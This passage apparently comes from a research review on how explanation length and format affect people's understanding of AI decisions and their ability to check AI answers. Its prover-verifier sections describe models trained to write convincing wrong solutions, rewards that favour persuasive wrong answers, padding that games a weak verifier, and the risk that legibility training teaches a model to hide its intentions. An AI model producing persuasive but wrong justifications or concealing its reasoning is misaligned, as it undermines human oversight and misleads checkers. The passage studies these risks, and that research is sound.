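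The shorter, contrastive explanations had a clearer advantage in trust. Median trust in the robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. People who received no explanation had medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either group. Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether a short explanation would also raise trust in a system that had made a mistake.

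The evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weak. Participants only rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings in one of the six scenarios. If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about 26% of the time. Winikoff also cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

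In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who had received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Such explanations also give readers more to disagree with, which would be an advantage if the system were wrong.

### Lines and new concepts in rule lists

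Two earlier experiments controlled the content of explanations more tightly. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used lists of rules about imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants read some observations about an alien and a recommended meal, then checked whether the rules supported the recommendation. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals.

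The lists had 2, 6 or 10 lines. A separate experiment varied the number of new concepts, such as "windy", which one list defined as an alien checking the news or coughing. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with 900 recruits, of whom 367 qualified. They added a simulation task, in which participants used the rules to choose a suitable recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which participants decided whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation.

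The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change to the rule list | Narayanan and colleagues: meals | Narayanan and colleagues: medicines | Lage and colleagues: meals | Lage and colleagues: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
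| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out where they occur, instead of naming and defining them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 added 26 to 30 seconds in the earlier study but only 8 to 9 in the later one. The later figures average over three tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

In every version, participants took longer to process a new concept than a new line. But they needed all the new concepts to reach the answer, while they could skip any line that did not apply. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cutting concepts would save readers more time than cutting lines.

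The last row of the table shows that readers were slower with named concepts, which surprised both teams, who had expected them to be quicker to use. Word count is therefore a poor guide to effort. Suppose a list uses the concept "windy" twice. Defining it takes six words ("checking the news or coughing: windy") and using it twice takes two more, for a total of eight. Writing out "checking the news or coughing" both times takes 10. A penalty on words would favour the named concept, even though it slows readers down.

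The effect of length on accuracy is less clear. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that it was small, but it may have been larger. For medicines, they report a statistically significant weight of −0.0171 per line, which they say comes from a logistic regression. In a logistic regression, that weight would mean that eight extra lines lower accuracy from 90% to about 89%, a change too small to reach significance with 73 people answering 12 questions each. If the weights are instead changes in the proportion of correct answers, eight extra lines lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points for medicines and 9 for meals.

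Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length on accuracy, though their estimates were slightly positive. They point out that participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so people may have handled harder lists by slowing down. In the earlier study, accuracy rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully.

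Participants in both studies gave longer lists worse ratings. On a 10-point scale, eight extra lines lowered the average rating by about 1.3 points for meals and 1.5 for medicines. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect pay, because workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

These experiments could not detect the main risk of a length penalty, which is that a model may leave out what the reader needs. The two-line list left nothing out because it described an alien with simpler tastes than the ten-line list did, whereas a length penalty encourages a model to write less about the same decision. Lage and colleagues cite a small study of a recommender system in which people needed complete explanations to accurately understand how the system worked. They also cite an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made a model's predictions harder to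 anticipate.

### How many concepts a reader can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested a limit on the number of items in an explanation. They used a classifier that sorts photographs into scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. A concept-based explanation lists visible things, called concepts, and gives each a weight. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The full list has 37 concepts, and some methods use more than a thousand.

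The researchers kept the lists short with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so that the less useful concepts drop out. This penalty shortens a list as a length penalty shortens prose.

In one study, 125 people each saw 10 photographs. Some participants received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts appeared in each photograph. The interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and these participants then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. Another group saw example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

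| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took 2.7 times as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and recognised fewer of the concepts, but their prediction accuracy hardly changed. They did almost as well with the example photographs, in even less time.

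The accuracy figures for concepts are a fairly indirect measure of understanding. They record whether the participant's marks gave the correct scene the highest score in the interface, not whether the participant chose the correct scene. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect marks would lead to the right scene, so the errors show how often people misidentified objects, but little about whether they understood the weights.

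Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, but they base this mainly on participants' preferences. They showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the classifier's predictions, then asked which they would choose. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The photograph task included no more than 32 concepts, and recognition was already worse at 16 than at 8, so the experiment found no sudden drop at 32. The researchers also note that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

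The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be any meaningful unit. Lage and colleagues give the example of the nine letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This suggests measuring an explanation's length in separate ideas instead of words. Miller's figure doesn't translate directly into a limit for written explanations, though, because a reader can look back at the page.

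In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that explain a classifier's predictions. They erase concepts from the classifier's internal representation of an image and check whether its prediction changes. They look for sets that are enough to preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased, and for sets whose erasure changes it. Both kinds are minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from a set without losing its effect. A few short sets explained most of the images they examined.

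For some photographs of ships, the single concept "harbour" was enough for the classifier. This could be very useful to an auditor, because it suggests that the classifier can recognise a ship from its surroundings. But the method establishes what is enough for the classifier, and in the LimitedInk study, readers often needed more than that study's classifier did.

### Concise and detailed prose

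Prose explanations are harder to compare, because a longer text usually differs in style and content as well. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested two kinds of text for teaching people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible faults. The texts explained this strategy, which a program had learned, rather than an individual decision.

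Of the 144 people analysed, 42 read concise explanations by experts, 62 read longer ones by language models, and 40 had only practice problems and feedback. They then solved 15 problems involving circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The researchers scored each test a person chose by how much uncertainty it would remove. The three groups did not differ significantly on any type of problem.

The researchers also looked at the 56 people who had done best on the first problem. On circuits, those with concise explanations outperformed both other groups by about one standard deviation, a large difference. But this analysis was exploratory, and one problem is a rough way to identify able learners. The concise texts also focused on the central rule, so choosing better content may have helped as much as brevity.

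Language models' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much people learned. The models scored the longer kind of text above hand-written templates from earlier experiments, which they rated as lacking context and depth, even though those templates had successfully taught people. Using such ratings as a reward could therefore lead a model to write longer explanations that teach people nothing extra.

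People often want more detail, particularly in fact-checking. In *Explanation Preferences in XAI Fact-Checkers* (2022), a preliminary study with 22 participants, people clearly preferred explanations that used text or contained more details. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes an experiment in which written explanations made a fact-checking system seem easier to understand than highlighted features did. Yet explanations did not consistently improve the accuracy of people's fact-checking. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) tested explanations on 180 people and found little effect on their agreement with the system and sharply divided opinions about the explanations. Written explanations and highlights differ in format as well as length, so these results do not isolate the value of detail.

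*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied detail more directly, although it tested notices about the use of AI in news articles rather than explanations of decisions. Forty readers saw articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. About two thirds preferred detailed notices, but only the detailed notices lowered trust. Both kinds of notice led people to check sources more often. The loss of trust could be a good result if readers had been too trusting before, though a publisher might see it as a failure.

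### When the reader is a language model

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared types of explanation by simulatability, or how well they help a reader predict a model's other answers. They used language models instead of people as readers. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw one model's answer and predicted how that model would answer another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

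| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten as one concise sentence | 2.1 |
| Brief justification that the model wrote after answering | 3.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted, plus its key words | 8.6 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |

Quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Adding key words to the quoted sentence lowered the gain, although the chain rule implies that extra information should not hurt an ideal reader. The concise rewrite was more fluent than the direct quotation but did much worse.

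These gains only partly reflect a better understanding of the model. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's step-by-step reasoning, its predictions improved by 24.0 points for Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that was useful for predicting any of the models, such as the passage containing no answer.

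Hong and Roth repeated part of the comparison with a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, and step-by-step reasoning again did best. They leave open how closely such results match human understanding. In their earlier experiment, explanations helped language models much more than they helped human volunteers, so people might benefit less from the longer texts than models do.

### Why the results disagree

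The next table includes only experiments with human readers and shows what happened as explanations grew. A dash marks an outcome that the comparison did not cover.

| Source | What grew | Preference or rating | Speed | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | Number of reasons | Varied by scenario | – | Lower self-rating in one of six scenarios |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Lines of rules | Worse | Slower | Lower accuracy, by an uncertain amount |
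| Lage and colleagues | Lines of rules | Worse | Slower | No significant change |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Number of concepts | Most chose 8 to 32 | Slower | Almost no change |
| Ai and colleagues | Length and detail of prose | – | – | No significant overall change |

Speed is the only outcome with consistent results across the studies. Preferences may differ because some explanations required more work than others. Each addition meant more work for participants who had to search a rule list or judge every concept, whereas someone reading a fact-check can skip details that seem unimportant and may like having them available.

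Prior knowledge could also explain some of the disagreement. The alien experiments deliberately removed it, so every participant needed the rules. In ordinary use, an explanation may repeat what the reader already knows. Winikoff cites an experiment in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly for this reason. Readers who know very little have trouble with concise text because they must fill in the gaps themselves. This would fit an exploratory result from Ai and colleagues, in which only the stronger learners seemed to benefit from concise explanations.

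The same explanation can therefore be too long for one reader and too short for another. Someone who has used the restaurant-review classifier for months may only need to be told that food counts for more than service, while a new user may also need an example.

The reader's task can matter more than the explanation's length. In Lage and colleagues' rule-length experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while eight extra lines added only 8 to 9 seconds. People also answered the counterfactual questions less accurately. A length that suits someone applying a rule may not suit someone working out what would change the decision.

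Some readers barely look at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment with an attention test hidden inside an AI system's explanation, which 87% of the people shown it failed. The test appeared in the easiest problem, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read closely. Across the experiment, decisions took about 46% less time when the system agreed with the participant. Estimates based on word count will therefore overstate how much reading time a shorter explanation saves, at least when the reader already agrees with the answer.

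Readers may also use an explanation in place of the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking facts with an AI system relied on the evidence in every condition but consulted it less often when they also had a written explanation. A longer explanation could take less time overall than a shorter one that sends the reader back to the sources.

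## Checking machine answers: time limits, long solutions and readers' confidence

A person can check whether an answer is right without knowing how the model found it. A clear proof is easy to check even if the model guessed the answer and wrote the proof afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, noting that a text can be legible without explaining the model, or explain the model without being legible. Their experiment at OpenAI adapted an idea that others had tried mostly on toy problems, and later work on checkable text builds on it.

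### Solutions that people could no longer follow

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. In the simplest version, a program checked only the final answer, so the reward didn't depend on whether the solution was readable. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions got longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Accuracy finally dropped when solutions reached the maximum length. Rewarding correctness alone doesn't always lengthen text, since the same kind of reward shortened responses in Arora and Zanette's experiment.

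To measure legibility, the researchers recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person had 45 seconds per solution and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and the researchers told them they might not have time to read everything.

People could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before this training. They judged later solutions less accurately and took longer to reach a correct judgement. The decline was largest for problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

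One sample task has a 57-word question about the total weight of a container and five animals, and a solution of about 180 words, not counting the sums. Reading both at 240 words a minute takes about a minute, so a checker who reads every word runs out of time before the end.

With such a limit, extra length alone could lower accuracy. But Kirchner and colleagues did not isolate the effect of length, because the later solutions were stranger as well as longer. They could have deleted the repeated solutions and tested the remaining text, or given some checkers unlimited time. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that people struggled with the new style, but not how much of the difficulty came from length.

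### Training with a small verifier

Their remedy adds a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which reads a problem with a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The model that writes the solutions, called the prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In an adversarial role, the prover also writes convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier can learn to reject them.

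The aim is a pair of models with two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the prover's kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover can write anything, the two are in equilibrium exactly when they have both properties. Real models can only approximate this, so training alternates between the prover and the verifier. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions written in earlier rounds.

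The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with its average score for the prover's other solutions to the same problem. In the prover's ordinary role, the rewards work out as follows for scores 0.5 above and below that average:

| | 0.5 above average | 0.5 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong solution | −0.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets a reward of −1, less than a wrong solution that slightly convinces it. The researchers chose this reward to put acceptance ahead of correctness. They also tried one that ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, much as a gated length penalty protects quality. Training went less well with that reward, possibly because the verifier could learn to judge solutions by their style instead of the mathematics. They did not test that version on people.

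Under the reward in the table, people judged the prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, the model's solutions were as legible as before training, and it solved considerably more problems, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the model trained for legibility and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The reward may account for some of the gap, since it penalises correct solutions that the verifier scores low.

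The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One as large as the prover led to accurate but illegible solutions, and one with a ten-thousandth of its power made training unstable. With the smallest verifier, a solution to a problem about a family's ages opens with "let us define some useful concepts to help better understand", continues this way for several sentences, and ends by giving the father's age as 385 dollars. The verifier may have rewarded such padding because it was too weak to follow the mathematics, although Kirchner and colleagues caution that they did not tune the settings for each size.

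The paper also reports a flaw in an earlier human study. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy from round to round. This study is the source of the finding that people became worse at judging the adversarial solutions, which makes that finding weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The finding that ordinary solutions became easier to check comes from the larger study, which assigned solutions at random.

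### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, while another turned the result into a readable proof. This would avoid rewarding the reasoning itself for being legible, which could lower accuracy and teach the model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system from small open models. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A separate model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a verifier to check. Kim and Lee also relaxed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept correct solutions, but the system need not solve every problem, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs for others.

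The translator writes four versions of each solution. The reward for a version is

- −2, if it changes the solver's answer, or if the verifier scores it no higher than the average version
- its score above that average, if the solver's answer is right
- minus its score above that average, if the solver's answer is wrong

The last rule should stop the translator from making wrong answers as persuasive as possible, but the reward still pushes it to make them at least moderately convincing. A convincing version of a wrong answer always earns more than the −2 given to an unconvincing one, because with only four versions a standardised score cannot be more than about 1.7 above the average. This incentive is a reason to test the results on people.

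Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. However, the comparison with the single prover may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of its low score.

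The paper calls a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is a much narrower standard than requiring the translation to show how the solver reached that answer, because the translator can reach the same answer by a different argument. A reader could use the translation to check the answer but not to learn how the solver found it.

The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, even though the reward contained no length term. Kim and Lee did not run a human experiment, so it is unknown whether people can check these solutions more easily. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites both papers for the claim that legible reasoning transfers to human verifiers, but only the OpenAI study supports it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews this line of work, also credits only Kirchner and colleagues with a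 result on human raters. A proper test would need to include the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total, because a translator that makes right solutions clearer might also make wrong ones harder to reject.

### Displays that keep the steps

A developer can change how a solution appears on the screen without rewriting it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this on 125 undergraduates. Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained an error. With no time limit, the students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

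The baseline was ordinary text. One interactive format split that text into steps that the students moved through with buttons. Another showed the steps as lines of simple program code, and a third showed them as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the results that depended on it.

| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
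| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The three did not differ significantly from one another in correct judgements.

The percentages of correct judgements can mislead because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the score by making students more suspicious, and with only one correct solution per student, the experiment could hardly detect this. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, since general suspicion does not reveal where the error is. The diagram's advantage was also larger on this measure, at 19 points against 12 for correct judgements.

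Students were faster on average with the interactive formats, but no difference between any two formats was significant. Individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 seconds. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but give the same test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and time. At least two of the three are probably copying errors, so the experiment is better evidence for accuracy than for speed.

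Structure seems to have helped without removing any of the reasoning. To keep the content constant, the researchers had a language model label the facts, formulas and calculations in each solution, then generated all four formats from the labels. The interactive formats also added a short summary of the quantities in the problem, gave each quantity its own colour and kept the question visible beside the solution. Any of these features could have caused the improvement, because the experiment didn't test them separately.

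*ReTrace* (2025) tested displays that group a model's reasoning into phases, such as finding an initial solution and checking it. Readers estimated what share of the reasoning the model had spent on checking. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 points with the displays. Readers also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy when they used the displays. These tasks test how well readers understand the reasoning more than how well they can check it, but the results suggest that a long text can be easier to use if readers can see its structure.

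### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A reader who cannot follow a solution may judge it by appearances, including its length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how an answer's length affects readers' confidence in it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their main experiment on length, 179 people each saw answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The first two models answered multiple-choice questions, and the third answered trivia questions.

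Each answer came with a long explanation, a short explanation, or only a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers obtained the long explanations by giving the model no instruction about length, and the short ones by asking it to use as few words as possible.

| Model | Long explanation (median words) | Short explanation (median words) | Statement only (median words) |
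|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The researchers also varied the wording, so that a text of any length could express low, medium or high certainty. The wording strongly affected readers, who gave lower probabilities to answers with "not sure" than to those with "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers were also more confident in an answer when they read a short explanation than when they read only the statement, and more confident still when they read a long one.

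Long explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often a reader had given the right answer the higher probability. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Readers of long explanations scored 0.54 on average, and readers of the nine-word statements scored 0.57. The statistical analysis gives moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

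The statements of certainty could not have helped readers much, because each question appeared about equally often with each level of certainty, whatever the model's actual confidence. The score of 0.57 must therefore mainly reflect what people could tell from the question and the answer, and about a hundred words of explanation added nothing to that. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

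The models had more useful information than their explanations conveyed. In a separate experiment, readers who saw the models' default explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78.

The researchers then simulated a system that passes on some of this information by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A few accurate words about certainty can therefore help a checker more than a long justification.

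In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgement but did not make their choices more accurate, since most didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with the right one.

Models that learn from people's preferences may be especially likely to write persuasive explanations, since raters tend to favour longer text. The explanations in this experiment were also biased, because the model chose an answer first and then had to justify it, whether that answer was right or wrong.

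### Summaries, full reasoning and arguments against

Several 2026 experiments compared other kinds of text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that their participants, high-school graduates, would mostly be unable to solve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, half of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each.

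| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning, under 250 words | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer, up to 250 words | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against, up to 250 words each | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

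Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improved their judgement. The table doesn't fully support this. Compared with seeing only the answer, full reasoning raised the acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It also produced the same share of correct judgements as the two-sided explanation. Readers of full reasoning accepted more answers overall than readers of the two-sided explanation, so they accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. The two-sided explanation would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

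All of these differences are uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, more than twice the gap between the summary and the full reasoning. The 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations is more suggestive, but it isn't evidence for brevity, because the two-sided text could be twice as long. Reasons against an answer probably help a checker more than additional reasons for it.

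One of the study's examples shows what a summary can lose. The model's full reasoning evaluates an integral line by line, but the summary replaces the calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result. A reader who knows calculus could check the full reasoning but would have to redo the calculation to check the summary. But the summary sensibly leaves out several sentences at the end of the full reasoning about how to format the answer.

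The best length may also depend on the reader's ability. Participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time were right 61.7% of the time with full reasoning and 51.8% with a summary. Those who said they already knew the answer did better with the summary, at 79.2% against 63.6%. Some of these groups were small, so the pattern needs confirmation, but one possible explanation is that knowledgeable readers can fill in the missing steps.

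Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how well a text helped readers check answers. Readers rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the answer in 83% of cases, more than any other text, but they also accepted the most wrong answers after reading it. They rated full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested length directly and found the best results at medium lengths. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. The texts ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained a planted error. For wrong answers, the estimated probability of a person noticing the error was 25% for the shortest third of the texts, 54% for the middle third and 31% for the longest third. For right answers, accuracy was between 71% and 81% at all lengths.

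This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The researchers sorted the texts into thirds after generating them, so each length group covered different questions. With seven wrong answers divided among three groups, each group's result depends on only two or three texts, and one unusually easy error could produce the peak at medium length. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 13% to 42% for short texts and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

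The errors were also unusual. Friedman and colleagues changed only the conclusion and left the correct reasoning in place, so a reader could find the error by noticing that the conclusion did not match the reasoning. Several participants noticed a sudden switch at the end. Errors in the middle of an argument may need a different kind of reading and a different amount of text. The researchers recommend an experiment with texts of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

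Other results support the concern about persuasion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI system's predictions more often when explanations accompanied them. Much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to help people check answers about documents. Passages from the document and explanations written by a language model both made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. However, people given the written explanations were worse at detecting errors, so some of the time they saved may have come from accepting answers too readily.

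### Explicit steps and padding

The problem about the five animals shows which words help a checker. The pink frog weighs 50 pounds, as do the beetle and the toad. The frog is 20 pounds heavier than the bird and 10 pounds lighter than the snake, and the container weighs 20 pounds. The 180-word solution could be this short:

> Bird: 50 − 20 = 30. Snake: 50 + 10 = 60. Frog, beetle and toad: 50 each. Total with container: 30 + 60 + 150 + 20 = 260.

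This version includes every step the answer depends on, in 22 words and numbers. Explicit steps make a text longer, but they can make it quicker to check. Suppose the model had mistakenly subtracted 10 pounds to find the snake's weight. The text would contain "50 − 10 = 40", which a reader could compare with the question in a few seconds. If the model had written only "240 pounds", the reader would have to solve the whole problem to find the mistake.

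Most of the other words in the original solution are padding, and under a 45-second limit they take time a checker needs for the sums. But some repetition is useful. One paragraph lists all five weights together before adding them, so the reader doesn't have to look back. The summary of quantities in Zhou and colleagues' displays helps in a similar way.

A uniform penalty on each token applies equally to calculations and padding. If the rest of the reward checks only the final answer, the reward will favour a bare answer such as "260 pounds" over one with working. Using a verifier can preserve the steps, but perhaps only if it needs them to check the answer. A verifier that can solve the problem unaided might accept the bare answer, which may be another reason to use one much weaker than the prover.

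The best test of a shorter explanation is how often people correctly judge an answer in a fixed time, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the answers were all right or all wrong, people could score well by giving the same verdict every time. It would also help to plant errors at different points, since an explanation can make a false conclusion easy to spot while obscuring a faulty calculation.

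People who inspected models' reasoning in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) looked for errors in different places. Some started with the overall plan, some with the key assumptions and results, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. They found long-winded reasoning less coherent and recommended concise formats that highlight assumptions and turning points. Such highlights would let each person find the relevant part without the developer having to choose one part for everyone.

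Readers can check arithmetic from its visible steps by redoing each sum, but the steps can't confirm a claim about the world, such as the date of a battle, which may be wrong even if every inference from it is sound. Participants in the same study searched the web to check such claims. *Justified or Just Convincing?* also argues that making answers easier to verify requires outside information suited to the subject. If an answer is about a long report, a ten-word quotation with a page number may let a reader check it in under a minute, while a hundred words of fluent reasoning without one still leave the reader to search the report.
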